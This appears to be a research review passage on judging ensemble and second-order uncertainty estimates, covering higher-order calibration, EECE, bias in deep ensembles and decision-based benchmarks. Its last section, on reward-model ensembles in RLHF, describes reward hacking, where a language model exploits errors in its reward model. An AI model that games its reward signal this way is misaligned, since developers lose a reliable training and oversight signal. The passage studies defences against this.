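Suppose a two-member ensemble has an averaged prediction of (0.5, 0.5) for each of 1,000 photographs, because one member is always certain of "cat" and the other of "dog". Interpreted as a second-order distribution, the two predictions imply that the true probability of "cat" is 1 for about half of the photographs and 0 for the rest. This may be false, because every photograph might be so blurred that the true probability is 0.5. Hofman and colleagues note that measures of uncertainty have no observable baseline, so researchers usually judge them by how well they help with some other task. A more direct test requires several labels per photograph or many more trained networks.

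### Why one label per input is not enough

A loss for second-order predictions takes the reported distribution Q and the observed label y, and returns a number L(Q, y). Let Q* describe how the true probabilities vary over the photographs, and let p̄* be its mean. The expected loss of reporting Q is

Σ_y p̄*(y) L(Q, y)

Only the mean of Q* appears in the formula, so a report has the same expected loss whether every photograph has a true probability of 0.5 or half have a true probability of 1 and the other half 0. If the loss made "always 0.5" the single best report in the first case, that report would also be the single best in the second, where it is false. Therefore, no loss on single labels can be strictly proper for second-order predictions.

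*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) reaches this conclusion for both classification and regression. Its classification theorem covers two kinds of loss. The first decreases whenever the report's mean gives the observed label a higher probability. The second penalises concentrated distributions so heavily that a flatter report can score better than an honest one.

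The theorem as worded is too strong, because it also rules out losses under which the honest report ties for best. The Brier score of the averaged prediction is a loss of the first kind, and no report has a better expected score than the honest one. However, every other report with the same mean does equally well, so the score still gives no reason to report the spread honestly. (Joint log loss on different inputs avoids the problem by testing how their labels vary together.)

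### Evidential networks

The second-order distribution that an evidential network outputs is usually a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters act like counts of past observations. A typical training loss is

(mean log loss of distributions drawn from Q) + λ × (KL divergence of Q from the uniform distribution)

Without the second term, the loss would favour putting all the weight on a single prediction, because of Jensen's inequality, and the network would learn to report no epistemic uncertainty. The second term counteracts this. In 2022, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already shown that published losses of this type do not reward accurate reports of epistemic uncertainty.

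If a network is flexible enough to fit each input separately, and class k makes up a fraction f_k of an input's training labels, the loss is lowest when the network outputs a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + f_k/λ. This is the posterior from a uniform prior after 1/λ labels in those proportions. With λ = 0.1, the output for a fair coin is the posterior after five heads and five tails, with a standard deviation of 0.14 for the probability of heads, whether the training data contained ten tosses or a million. The spread therefore depends on the developer's choice of λ and not on the amount of data. A real network also generalises between inputs, so its spread may still grow in unfamiliar regions, but the loss does not ensure that it grows by the right amount.

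Bengs and colleagues show that their regression theorem covers the loss used in deep evidential regression, the best-known evidential method for numerical outcomes. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and start from a prior, which influences the model's uncertainty estimates. The result means that single labels cannot confirm an ensemble's spread, but it does not show that the spread is wrong, since the spread comes from training separate networks.

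### Two labels for the same input

A second independent label distinguishes the two cases:

| | True probability always 0.5 | True probability 1 or 0, equally often |
|---|---|---|
| First label is "cat" | 50% | 50% |
| Both labels are "cat" | 25% | 50% |
| Both labels are "dog" | 25% | 50% |
| The labels differ | 50% | 0% |

Bengs and colleagues considered this kind of test impossible in principle, because each input has only one true distribution. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by treating the second-order distribution as a description of all the inputs that receive the same prediction. The true probabilities can vary within such a group, and repeated labels for the same input show how much.

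For a yes-or-no outcome, an evaluator can run a simple version of the test. Let m be the averaged prediction for an input, p its true probability, and y₁ and y₂ two independent labels, each 1 or 0. The expected value of

(m − y₁)(m − y₂)

is (m − p)², because the randomness in two independent labels cancels out. In the cat-and-dog example, the product is 0.25 when the labels agree and −0.25 when they differ. It averages 0 if the true probability is always 0.5, and 0.25 if it is always 1 or 0. The variance of the members' predictions is also 0 if both predict 0.5, and 0.25 if they predict 1 and 0. The evaluator can therefore compare the average product with the average variance. If every true probability is 0.5, 1,000 photographs with two labels each give the average product a standard error of about 0.008.

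This is the class-probability version of comparing the spread of numerical samples with the error of their mean. A small ensemble needs the same correction if its members are random draws from a larger set of possible networks. With five members, the squared error should be 1.5 times the members' variance.

### From two labels to k

Ahdritz and colleagues call k independent labels for one input a k-snapshot. The predicted frequency of a snapshot under a second-order distribution is the probability of getting it by picking a member at random and drawing k labels from that member's prediction. The model is kth-order calibrated if, within each group of inputs that receive the same prediction, snapshots occur with the predicted frequencies. With k = 1, this is ordinary calibration. As k grows, it approaches higher-order calibration, in which the predicted second-order distribution matches the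 distribution of true probabilities in the group. Hoarau's epistemic calibration is weaker because it requires only the mean to be right in each group.

If a model is higher-order calibrated, the standard decomposition of entropy has a definite meaning, with no assumptions about the data. Within a group of inputs that the model treats alike, the mean entropy of the members equals the average true entropy of the inputs. The mutual information equals the average KL divergence of the inputs' true distributions from their mean, so it measures how much those distributions differ.

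These guarantees hold on average over the group, not for each input. A model that gave every photograph the same prediction could satisfy them if that prediction correctly described how the true probabilities vary over the dataset. It would rightly report high epistemic uncertainty, because it cannot distinguish between the photographs.

Checking the average entropy alone is not enough. If every photograph clearly shows either a cat or a dog, the true entropy is always zero, but so is the entropy of a model that always assigns probability 1 to the wrong animal. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a model is higher-order calibrated exactly when its estimates are right on average for every concave measure of uncertainty, including those that treat the classes differently.

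### How many labels the test requires

Two labels per input determine the mean and variance of the true probabilities for a yes-or-no outcome. That is enough to decompose the Brier score, but entropy also depends on the rest of the distribution. For example, two groups of inputs can both have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16 but differ in average entropy. In the first group, the true probability is 0.1 for half the inputs and 0.9 for the other half. In the second, it is 0 for 32%, 0.5 for 36% and 1 for 32%. The average entropies are 0.325 and 0.250, but both groups produce exactly the same frequencies of pairs and triples of labels. A difference first appears with four labels per input, which all agree for 65.6% of inputs in the first group and 68.5% in the second. Detecting a difference this small would take over 1,000 inputs.

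Ahdritz and colleagues measure the distance between two second-order distributions by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other, on a scale from 0 to 2. They show that using k labels per input instead of the true probabilities adds at most K/(2√k) to the calibration error, where K is the number of classes. Reducing this bound to 0.1 takes 100 labels per input with two classes and 2,500 with ten.

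They propose two ways to build a calibrated model. A developer can train a network to predict whole snapshots, treating each possible snapshot as a class. Alternatively, the developer can sort an ordinary classifier's predictions into groups, collect snapshots for some inputs in each group, and use the observed snapshots as that group's second-order distribution. The second method needs repeated labels only for a calibration set, and it produces a spread without any ensemble. The table shows how many inputs per group their theorem requires for the stored snapshots to be within 0.1 of the correct distribution of snapshots, with 95% probability:

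| Classes | Labels per input | Possible snapshots | Inputs per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | about 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | about 2,100 |
| 10 | 2 | 55 | about 8,200 |
| 10 | 10 | 92,378 | about 12.8 million |

The theorem covers the worst case, and in practice far fewer inputs may be enough. But because the number of inputs needed grows with the number of classes, an evaluator with many classes should probably test a few important yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether a lesion is malignant.

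### An experiment with human labels

Ahdritz and colleagues tried the second method on CIFAR-10H, which has at least 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. They treated the label frequencies as the true probabilities. They trained an ordinary network on 45,000 other images with one label each, then used half of the relabelled images for calibration and half for testing. They sorted the images into 100 groups by the network's top class and the probability it gave that class.

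The estimates of average true entropy became more accurate as the snapshots grew, and were clearly better with more than two labels. Some of this improvement comes simply from calculating entropy with more labels. For an image with a true probability of 0.5, two labels agree half the time, which gives an entropy of 0, and differ half the time, which gives 0.693. The average is 0.347, half the true value. With ten labels, the average is 0.640. The experiment therefore does not separate the benefit of better calibration from that of more precise frequencies.

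The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly unusual ones, such as objects seen from odd angles or closely cropped, but people identified them easily. Those with the highest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurred or ambiguous, and the annotators disagreed about them. A few of these looked clear, including one of a cat held by a person, but the annotators had still disagreed about them. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned something about the labels that is not obvious from looking at the images.

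### Random outcomes and mistaken annotators

Annotator error could also explain the divided labels. Suppose a fifth of annotators click "dog" for a photograph of a cat. If the task is to identify the animal, their disagreement is measurement error, and a model that gives "cat" a probability of 1 is right. The disagreement is real randomness in the outcome when the task is to predict what people will say.

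Occasional annotator mistakes could account for much of the apparent aleatoric uncertainty in CIFAR-10H, where the mean entropy is only 0.17. If annotators chose the wrong one of two classes 5% of the time on perfectly clear images, two labels for the same image would differ 9.5% of the time, and the label frequencies would have an entropy of about 0.20.

Errors that annotators share make their labels understate uncertainty. If nearly everyone mistakes a husky for a wolf, the labels agree and the image seems to have almost no uncertainty. Labels from colleagues who have discussed a case, or from one annotator asked twice, may also agree too often because they are not independent.

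Repeated labels measure real randomness when each is a new outcome under the same conditions, such as another toss of the same coin. Ahdritz and colleagues mention distillation as a case where this is easy, because a developer can query the larger model as often as needed. They also acknowledge that a patient's health outcome occurs only once. Two doctors' opinions about an X-ray show how doctors judge it, which may differ from the chance that the patient will recover. To estimate annotator error, an evaluator can include images whose true class is known from another source, such as a biopsy, and measure how often annotators mislabel them.

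### The Expected Epistemic Calibration Error

Hoarau's Expected Epistemic Calibration Error (EECE) needs only one label per input, which is all that most datasets have. Hoarau restates epistemic calibration as a condition on the spread of the members' predictions. In every group of inputs with the same list of member predictions, the mean squared distance of those predictions from the observed frequency should equal their variance.

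To estimate the EECE, the evaluator treats each input's M predictions as a point in M dimensions and sorts the points into clusters. The error for one cluster is

|(1/M) Σ_m (r − c_m)² − v|

where r is the observed frequency of the event, c_m is member m's mean prediction in the cluster, and v is the average variance among the members at each input. The EECE is the average over clusters, weighted by their size.

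Despite its name, the measure does not test whether the amount of spread is right. The first term equals (r − c̄)² plus the variance of the c_m, where c̄ is their mean. If each member makes the same prediction for every input in a cluster, that variance equals v and cancels, as Hoarau's proof shows, leaving only the squared calibration error of the average. If half of the 1,000 photographs show cats, the EECE is zero whether the members predict 0.5 and 0.5 or 1 and 0, and whatever the true probabilities are.

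The EECE does detect one fault that ordinary calibration error misses. In the earlier example, two groups both had an average prediction of 0.7, but their outcome frequencies were 0.8 and 0.6. The ordinary error is zero, and the EECE is 0.01.

The EECE also depends on how the inputs are clustered. If the members predict (0.9, 0.1) at half of a cluster's inputs and (0.1, 0.9) at the other half, each member's mean is 0.5 but v is 0.16. The EECE is then 0.16 even if half of the outcomes are positive, as the average predicts. Very small clusters add error because chance variation in r raises the expected squared error by r(1 − r)/n for a cluster of n inputs, or 0.005 for 50 inputs with a frequency of 0.5. On simulated data with 10,000 test points, Hoarau found that about 200 clusters gave the best estimate for a deep ensemble.

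The table gives the range of each error over Hoarau's ten yes-or-no tasks from CIFAR-10:

| Method | Ordinary calibration error | EECE |
|---|---|---|
| DropConnect | 0.01–0.03 | 0.00 |
| Dropout | 0.01–0.02 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.01–0.04 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.03–0.07 | 0.01 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.01–0.19 | 0.00–0.24 |
| Random forest | 0.01–0.04 | 0.03–0.04 |

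DropConnect creates members by randomly removing connections, and the Laplace approximation fits a bell curve to the posterior around one trained network. Bayesian logistic regression came second to last on average only because of one task, recognising trucks. On the other nine tasks, its EECE rounded to zero.

The random forest's result may be misleading. An EECE of 0.04 would normally mean that the frequency and the average differ by about 0.2 in a typical cluster, yet the ordinary calibration error was never above 0.04. Large differences in opposite directions could cancel out and explain this, but so could clusters that mix inputs with different predictions, since individual trees can give very different predictions for similar inputs. Computing (r − c̄)² directly would show which explanation is right.

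Hoarau defines the measure only for yes-or-no outcomes. Testing "cat or not cat" does not show whether members disagree about dogs and deer, and separate models for ten such tasks may behave differently from one ten-class classifier. Only about a tenth of the images in each task are positive, so a model that always predicted 0.1 would have an EECE near zero. With two labels per input, an evaluator could keep Hoarau's clusters and compare the average of (m − y₁)(m − y₂) with v to test the amount of spread.

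### Errors that retraining would reveal

Jiménez and colleagues argue that the amount of spread is usually wrong. For a numerical outcome and squared error, the expected error of a trained network at one input has four parts:

noise + squared bias + variance from the training sample + variance from random seeds

A deep ensemble's spread reflects only the variance from random seeds. Averaging M members divides this variance by M but leaves the bias and the variance from the training sample unchanged. The spread therefore measures a source of error that averaging has already reduced, which is a serious limitation for anyone who uses the averaged prediction.

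To measure the missing parts, Jiménez and colleagues simulated data from a known curve. On the left, the curve oscillates rapidly and the data contain almost no noise. On the right, it is smooth and the data are noisy. They drew 20 separate datasets and trained 10 networks on each, then used the variance among the 200 networks as a reference. They compared this with the spread that each method reported after training on a single dataset. The table also includes the square of each method's average bias, which puts the bias on the same scale as the variance:

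| Method | Variance, 100 points | Squared average bias, 100 points | Variance, 500 points | Squared average bias, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Bagging | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.032 | 0.378 | 0.017 |
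| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.018 | 0.487 | 0.013 |

The deep ensemble's variance was about a sixth of the reference value with 100 training points and less than a third with 500. Its squared bias was two to three times its variance. The bias also inflated its estimate of the noise, and with 100 points it overstated the noise's standard deviation by 0.235 on average.

At 100 points, the average spread of the last three methods was not below the reference, although Jiménez and colleagues write that every method's spread was. The last two methods overstated the variance by factors of about 50 and 100, which the researchers attribute to a failure to learn the curve. Their advice to treat the spread as a lower bound on reducible uncertainty is therefore unsafe for these methods.

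They also trained networks to predict the logarithm of each trip's duration for 1.2 million New York taxi trips. They split the training data into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. The published averages imply a reference variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from random seeds and 0.0033 from the training sample. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the data had a variance of 0.0083, or 64% of the reference. Its variance was below the reference for most trips (70% or 80%, depending on which of the paper's figures is right). Computing the reference requires enough data to train networks on many separate subsets, so this method cannot measure the variance of a model that uses the whole dataset.

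### Replies to the objection

Hoarau replies that the two positions are complementary. Nobody can measure a model's bias at every input, but an evaluator can check whether its predictions match observed frequencies over groups. This is true, but it does not show whether the members' disagreement can be trusted. The EECE would detect a bias shared by a whole cluster but miss biases that cancel within one, and it does not require the members' spread to reflect either kind of bias.

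Jain and Bates defend deep ensembles on the ground that random seeds account for most of the epistemic uncertainty. Their theory starts from Bayesian mutual information. With enough data and a correctly specified model, the mutual information for a yes-or-no outcome is approximately

(variance of the predicted probability) / (2p(1 − p))

Doubling the training data roughly halves the mutual information. The same variance among members' predictions also gives a higher mutual information when their average predicted probability, p, is near 0 or 1. For example, a standard deviation of 0.02 gives a mutual information of 0.0008 at p = 0.5 and 0.0042 at p = 0.05. Ranking inputs by variance can therefore give a different order than ranking them by mutual information.

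Jain and Bates prove that refitting a model to randomly reweighted copies of its training data gives the same result as the Bayesian calculation when the dataset is large. Their estimate splits into the seed and sample parts described earlier. On their four datasets, a deep ensemble's mutual information was between 84% and 98% of the seed part. In the taxi data, the sample part was about a third of the seed part, within the 11% to 66% range that Jain and Bates found. The two groups' measurements therefore agree fairly well, although the groups draw different conclusions.

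The theorem gives deep ensembles little support. It assumes that the data determine a single best set of weights and that training finds it. Every random seed would then produce the same network, so a deep ensemble would have no spread. Logistic regression, which Jain and Bates use to illustrate the theorem, normally behaves this way. The case for deep ensembles therefore depends on the experiments. The theorem also assumes a correctly specified model, which excludes the shared bias that Jiménez and colleagues emphasise. Jain and Bates acknowledge that this assumption may be unrealistic for neural networks.

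Inputs with two labels allow a more direct check. If m is the averaged prediction and y₁ and y₂ are the labels, the average of (m − y₁)(m − y₂) over these inputs estimates the squared error of m from every source, including bias the members share. If this estimate is three times the members' variance after the correction for a small ensemble, the members disagree too little, and their variance understates the squared error by a factor of three. Finding the cause would require retraining on different samples, and the result applies only to inputs like those that received two labels.

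## Testing the predictions on the decisions they serve

Even an accurate spread is only useful if it changes what somebody does. The last check is to carry out the user's task twice with the same trained networks. One run uses a score computed from all the members' predictions, usually mutual information. The control uses a score computed from the averaged prediction alone, such as its entropy. If the control does as well, the user can discard the members for that task. (The bandit problems on the Neural Testbed also tested decisions, but they compared methods with one another, not each method with its own average.)

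### Four tasks and the best score for each

In each task, the user gives every input a score and acts on the inputs with the highest scores. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, work out which score would be best for somebody who knew the true probabilities:

| Task | Best score for an input | Nearest estimate under log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain on risky inputs | Total expected loss of the prediction | Entropy of the average |
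| Abstain where the model is improvable | Regret | Mutual information |
| Detect unfamiliar inputs | Density among unfamiliar inputs divided by density among familiar ones | None |
| Choose an input to label | Expected fall in the retrained model's error | None for this goal |

The total expected loss is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have, plus the regret. The right abstention rule depends on what happens to the rejected inputs. If the user discards them for a fixed penalty, only the total loss matters. If an expert handles them instead, the same irreducible randomness remains, so deferring to the expert removes only the regret.

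Paplhám and colleagues illustrate the difference with two photographs. People are evenly divided about whether the first shows a cat or a dog, and the model predicts (0.5, 0.5), so its expected log loss is 0.693 and its regret is zero. Everyone agrees that the second shows a cat, but the model gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so its expected log loss is 0.598, all of it regret. If discarding a photograph incurs a loss of 0.65, a user should discard the first and keep the second. If consulting a perfect expert adds a loss of 0.1, a user should do so only for the second.

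If these predictions are ensemble averages, their entropies are 0.693 and 0.688, so the control barely distinguishes the two photographs. Keeping the spread of the members' predictions would show which photograph to send to the expert if the members agreed on the first and disagreed on the second.

Some users want to limit both the average loss and the average regret on the inputs they accept. Each limit acts like a price. If a unit of loss costs a and a unit of regret costs b, accepting an input with irreducible loss A and regret E costs

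a(A + E) + bE

Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best score for any such pair of limits is (1 − w)A + wE, where A is the irreducible loss, E is the regret, and w is between 1/2 and 1. Regret therefore always counts at least as much as irreducible loss. Setting w to 1/2 ranks inputs by total loss, and setting it to 1 ranks them by regret alone.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different problem because it doesn't involve the labels. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, thresholding the ratio of the density of unfamiliar inputs to that of familiar ones detects the largest share of unfamiliar inputs for any given rate of false alarms. A good detector should flag photographs from a new camera even if an ensemble classifies them perfectly and its members agree. More training data would reduce the members' disagreement but leave the ratio unchanged.

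The most useful data to label are those whose labels would most improve predictions across all inputs. Suppose one odd image among 10,000 has a regret of 2, and labelling it would remove all of that regret. This would lower the mean regret by 0.0002. Labelling one of 1,000 similar images with a regret of 0.1 each might halve the regret of the whole group, which would lower the mean by 0.005, or 25 times as much. Calculating the improvement exactly would mean retraining the model for every candidate and every possible label. Mutual information is instead the best score for learning as much as possible about the weights from one label.

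To measure how much the tasks differ, Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression problem in which they could compute every score exactly, and used each score to select 20% of the inputs. Only 26% of the inputs rejected by either kind of abstention were rejected by both. Abstention on risky inputs overlapped by at most 1% with either detection or labelling.

Labels can also be used to evaluate a model instead of improving it. Mittal and colleagues consider medical systems with recorded outcomes only for patients whom doctors chose to screen. The most useful patients to test next are those whose results would most reduce uncertainty about the system's average error in the whole population. Identifying them requires the individual members, because each member implies a different average error, and the averaged predictions do not determine how much those errors vary. On real and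 simulated data, a method that simulated the possible labels one step ahead substantially outperformed common heuristics. Some of those heuristics also use disagreement among models, so keeping the members cannot by itself explain the gain.

### Fourteen methods on images with many labels

Measuring regret requires the true probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues approximated them with the label frequencies in datasets where several people had labelled each image. They used CIFAR-10H, eight datasets from the DCIC collection (on subjects such as plankton and tree species), and APPA-REAL (in which people guess ages from photographs of faces). They ranked fourteen methods by how well each method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty performed on each task.

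For the two kinds of abstention, they accepted the images in order of increasing score and tracked the mean loss or regret of those accepted so far. They averaged this mean over all stages and rescaled the result so that the best possible order gets 0 and a random order gets 1. Suppose four images have regrets of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. In the best order, the running means are 0, 0, 0.067 and 0.2, which average 0.067. A random order averages 0.2. A score that swaps the last two images averages 0.1, which rescales to 0.25.

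The table shows how closely the ranking of methods by regret on CIFAR-10H matched their ranking on other tasks. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means unrelated ones:

| Compared with the regret ranking | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Detecting similar but unfamiliar images (CIFAR-100) | 0.18 |
| Detecting very different images, such as digits and textures | 0.04 |
| Choosing images to label | 0.18 |
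| Abstaining on risky images | 0.96 |
| The regret task with another random seed | 0.93 |

The regret ranking hardly changed between seeds, so noise alone does not explain the low correlations. DDU, which estimates how typical an image's internal features are of the training data, was the best detector of very different images but came thirteenth at choosing images to label. On the DCIC datasets, with networks trained on the label frequencies, it was again the best detector on average, but its mean score on the regret task was 0.949, barely better than a random order. Good detection of unfamiliar images is therefore little evidence that a method can identify where its predictions could improve.

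The rescaled score also does not measure how good the predictions are. An evidential network ordered its predictions best on CIFAR-10H, with a rescaled score of 0.153, but its area before rescaling was 0.814, the worst of the fourteen. A user who relies on the accepted predictions should check both figures.

The correlation of 0.96 is due more to the data than to the tasks. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69% of the typical method's expected loss, and ranking the images by either quantity gave almost the same order. The rankings differed more when Paplhám and colleagues trained networks on the label frequencies instead of one label per image. On the DCIC datasets with stable rankings, this change reduced regret's median share of expected loss from 59% to 37%. On one of them, Treeversity#6, it left a correlation of only 0.25 between the two abstention rankings.

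The researchers also tried using the true regret to choose images for labelling, which no real user could do. On seven DCIC datasets, it stayed within 3% of random choice when each new label was a full set of frequencies. With one label per image, it did worse than random choice on six of the seven. Standard scores from the same network beat it in 79 of 81 comparisons. Results on APPA-REAL were more mixed. With label frequencies, the true regret beat random choice for all fourteen methods, but for ten of them, one of the method's own estimates did better still. With one label per image, the true regret beat the method's epistemic estimate for ten of the fourteen. These results show that a score can identify exactly where a model is wrong and still be a poor way to choose which images to label next.

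### Spread against the entropy of the average

The rankings above compare methods, so they do not show whether any method needs its spread. For that, the benchmark also ran the tasks with each method's estimate of total uncertainty, which for an ensemble under log loss is the entropy of the average. The table gives the CIFAR-10H results for abstention, where lower is better. For labelling on CIFAR-10, it gives the retrained networks' test accuracy, averaged over all nine rounds of labelling:

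| Method | Regret task: mutual information | Regret task: entropy | Risky inputs: mutual information | Risky inputs: entropy | Labelling: mutual information | Labelling: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.495 | 0.461 | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| SWAG | 0.246 | 0.216 | 0.288 | 0.256 | 79.8% | 79.4% |
| Variational inference | 0.375 | 0.360 | 0.380 | 0.364 | 62.3% | 60.6% |
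| BatchEnsemble | 0.457 | 0.441 | 0.474 | 0.456 | 81.5% | 82.4% |
| Laplace approximation | 0.476 | 0.466 | 0.506 | 0.495 | 77.5% | 78.6% |
| Dropout | 0.540 | 0.501 | 0.573 | 0.532 | 78.6% | 78.7% |
| DropConnect | 0.552 | 0.485 | 0.596 | 0.530 | 77.7% | 79.6% |

(SWAG draws networks from around the weights reached late in training, and the members of a BatchEnsemble share most of their weights.)

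The entropy did better than mutual information on both risky inputs and the regret task. We would expect this on risky inputs, because the entropy estimates the total loss, but mutual information is in theory the right score for the regret task. On both tasks, the epistemic estimate did worse than the total estimate for twelve of the fourteen methods and tied for two. With the Brier score, one method did slightly better on the regret task with its epistemic estimate. With zero-one loss, the deep ensemble did worse on that task with the spread (0.347) than with the average (0.066). The spread under zero-one loss is zero when all members pick the same class, so most images tie and their order is random.

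Loss and regret are almost perfectly correlated on CIFAR-10H, so a good estimate of one is a good estimate of the other, which probably explains much of this. Five members also give only a rough estimate of mutual information, because it is a small difference between two entropies. For the deep ensemble, the members' mean entropy, which leaves out their disagreement, did as well as the entropy of the average, at 0.450.

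Data on which loss and regret order the images differently provide a fairer test of the spread. Two DCIC datasets with stable rankings, Pig and Treeversity#6, clearly met this condition. Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best possible trade-offs between loss, regret and the share of inputs accepted, with 0 as optimal and 1 as random. They compared each method's best single estimate with the best weighted sum of its aleatoric and epistemic estimates. For the median method, the sum narrowed the gap by only 4% on Pig and 9% on Treeversity#6, leaving gaps of 0.40 and 0.28. Even these figures overstate the benefit of the sum, because the researchers chose the weights on the test set. The largest gain on Treeversity#6 was 22%, for BatchEnsemble, so the members' disagreement was sometimes useful.

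For labelling, the results were mixed. On CIFAR-10, mutual information did better than the total estimate for four of thirteen methods and worse for seven. On APPA-REAL, with label frequencies, the epistemic estimate did better for eight of fourteen methods and worse for five. Most of the differences were small. These results weaken the earlier evidence that mutual information chooses better labels than the entropy of the average, but they fit the view in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that mutual information is useful but suboptimal when the goal is better predictions. On CIFAR-10, the benchmark picked 1,000 images at a time, scoring each one separately. A rule based on joint predictions might have used the members better by avoiding near-duplicates.

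Anyone who claims that spread works better than the entropy of the average should therefore name the task and the loss, and report both scores for the same networks. The benchmark used only one network architecture per dataset and mostly three seeds, and its label frequencies include annotators' mistakes.

An evaluator without repeated labels can often directly measure how well a score serves the decision. Suppose a clinic wants to send 10% of its cases to a specialist and is comparing two scores for choosing them. If the specialist judges all 1,000 held-out cases, the evaluator can calculate what errors and fees would have cost if the clinic had used each score to choose the 100 referrals. Only the cases referred under one score but not the other affect which score is cheaper to use.

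### The decisions that common scores stand for

Many evaluations use log loss or calibration error because nobody knows which decisions the predictions will serve. Schneider and colleagues asked which decisions are implicit in these scores. They call a score decision-aligned if it ranks predictions in the same order as the average loss from acting on them, taken over some weighted range of decisions.

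For a doctor who either treats or does not, rescale the costs so that a needless treatment costs c and a missed disease costs 1 − c. The doctor treats when the predicted probability exceeds c. If a sick patient has a predicted probability of f, every doctor with a threshold above f fails to treat and incurs a cost of 1 − c. Weighting the thresholds by 1/(c(1 − c)) and adding up the costs gives

∫ from f to 1 of (1 − c)/(c(1 − c)) dc = −ln f

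Log loss evaluates predictions as if doctors' decision thresholds clustered near 0 and 1. It gives slightly more weight to thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01 than to those between 0.1 and 0.5. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and accuracy uses only a threshold of 0.5.

These weights affect how much a reduction in log loss improves decisions. Lowering a healthy patient's predicted probability from 0.02 to 0.001 reduces the log loss for that patient by 0.019, but a doctor with a threshold of 0.1 would withhold treatment in either case. A reduction of 0.0043, the size of JUCAL's on the full DBpedia task, could improve many decisions or none, depending on which probabilities changed.

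Expected calibration error doesn't correspond to any weighting of such doctors. The total loss from treatment decisions is the sum of the losses for each patient, so whether a changed prediction helps one patient can't depend on the others. But whether the change lowers calibration error can depend on the other patients in the bin. Suppose two patients share a bin, and the prediction for the first, who is sick, rises from 0.6 to 0.9, which can only help that patient. If the second patient is also sick and has a prediction of 0.6, the calibration error falls from 0.4 to 0.25. If the second is healthy and has a prediction of 0.9, the error rises from 0.25 to 0.4.

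None of the scores that Schneider and colleagues examined is aligned with top-k selection over the full range of list lengths, because they all respond to predictions for items that never make the list. For numerical forecasts with the option to abstain for a fixed penalty, mean squared error scores forecasts as if nobody abstained. Log loss for bell-curve forecasts is aligned only if the variances and abstention penalties stay above some minimum. Even then, it gives penalties between 0.01 and 0.1 ten times as much weight as penalties between 0.1 and 1.

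Schneider and colleagues call these implicit weights pathological. That seems too harsh for the Brier score, since equal weights are a defensible choice when the user is unknown. They propose choosing a plausible weighting of decisions and averaging the losses over it, which always gives a proper score. An evaluator who knew that doctors' thresholds lay between 0.05 and 0.2 could put all the weight on that range.

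In one of their tests, a wind farm sold electricity a day ahead and risked a penalty if its output differed from its bid. They compared each score's ranking of a set of models with how much money each model earned. The median rank correlation was −0.24 for calibration error, −0.16 for log loss and 0.16 for two of their own scores. A correlation of 0.16 means the score put about 58% of pairs of models in the right order. The intervals around the correlations for both of their scores included zero, so this case supports their criticism of the usual scores more than it supports the replacements.

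Schneider and colleagues analyse only single predictive distributions, and they give several reasons for leaving out second-order predictions. Benchmarks almost always score averages, and no method for evaluating second-order predictions has broad acceptance. A single distribution is also easier to communicate, and a user who minimises expected loss needs only one distribution to choose the best action. The first two reasons describe current practice and do not show that the average is the right thing to evaluate. The last reason is the strongest, but it applies only to users who must act at once, not to those who can first seek more information. The paper itself describes an extension to second-order predictions as important.

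### Reward models that disagree

Developers of language models face a decision of this kind during training. They often train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted rewards. The language model may learn to exploit errors in the reward model, which is called reward hacking. Developers can use an ensemble of reward models to defend against this. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the most common way to quantify uncertainty about rewards, measured by the variance among their members.

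Developers must still choose how to combine the members. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

combined reward = −β ln [(1/M) Σ exp(−r_m/β)]

Here r_m is member m's reward, and β controls how much disagreement costs. A very large β gives the mean and a β near zero gives the minimum. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Suppose that five members give response A rewards of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −1, and all give response B a reward of 1.2:

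| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Minimum | −1 | 1.2 |
| Formula with β = 1 | 0.43 | 1.2 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β), with β = 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

A has the higher mean reward, but every rule that penalises disagreement ranks B higher. The variance rule can also be very inaccurate. With β = 0.1, it gives A a reward of −7.6, far below any member's prediction, whereas the full formula gives −0.84.

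For a single choice between fixed responses, the expected-loss argument favours the mean. The usual reason for penalising disagreement instead is that training searches for high scores, so it tends to find responses that the ensemble overrates. But the penalty does not follow from Bayesian reasoning alone. Hahami and colleagues derive it by assuming an adversary who shifts probability towards low rewards. Their Bayesian derivation gives the same formula with the signs reversed, which turns the penalty into a bonus and raises A's reward to 1.79. A developer who penalises disagreement is therefore choosing caution, either for its own sake or to correct for the search.

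The penalty is also hard to estimate. With five members, the relative error of the variance is about 71%, so an estimate of the 0.9 penalty in the table would typically be off by about 0.6.

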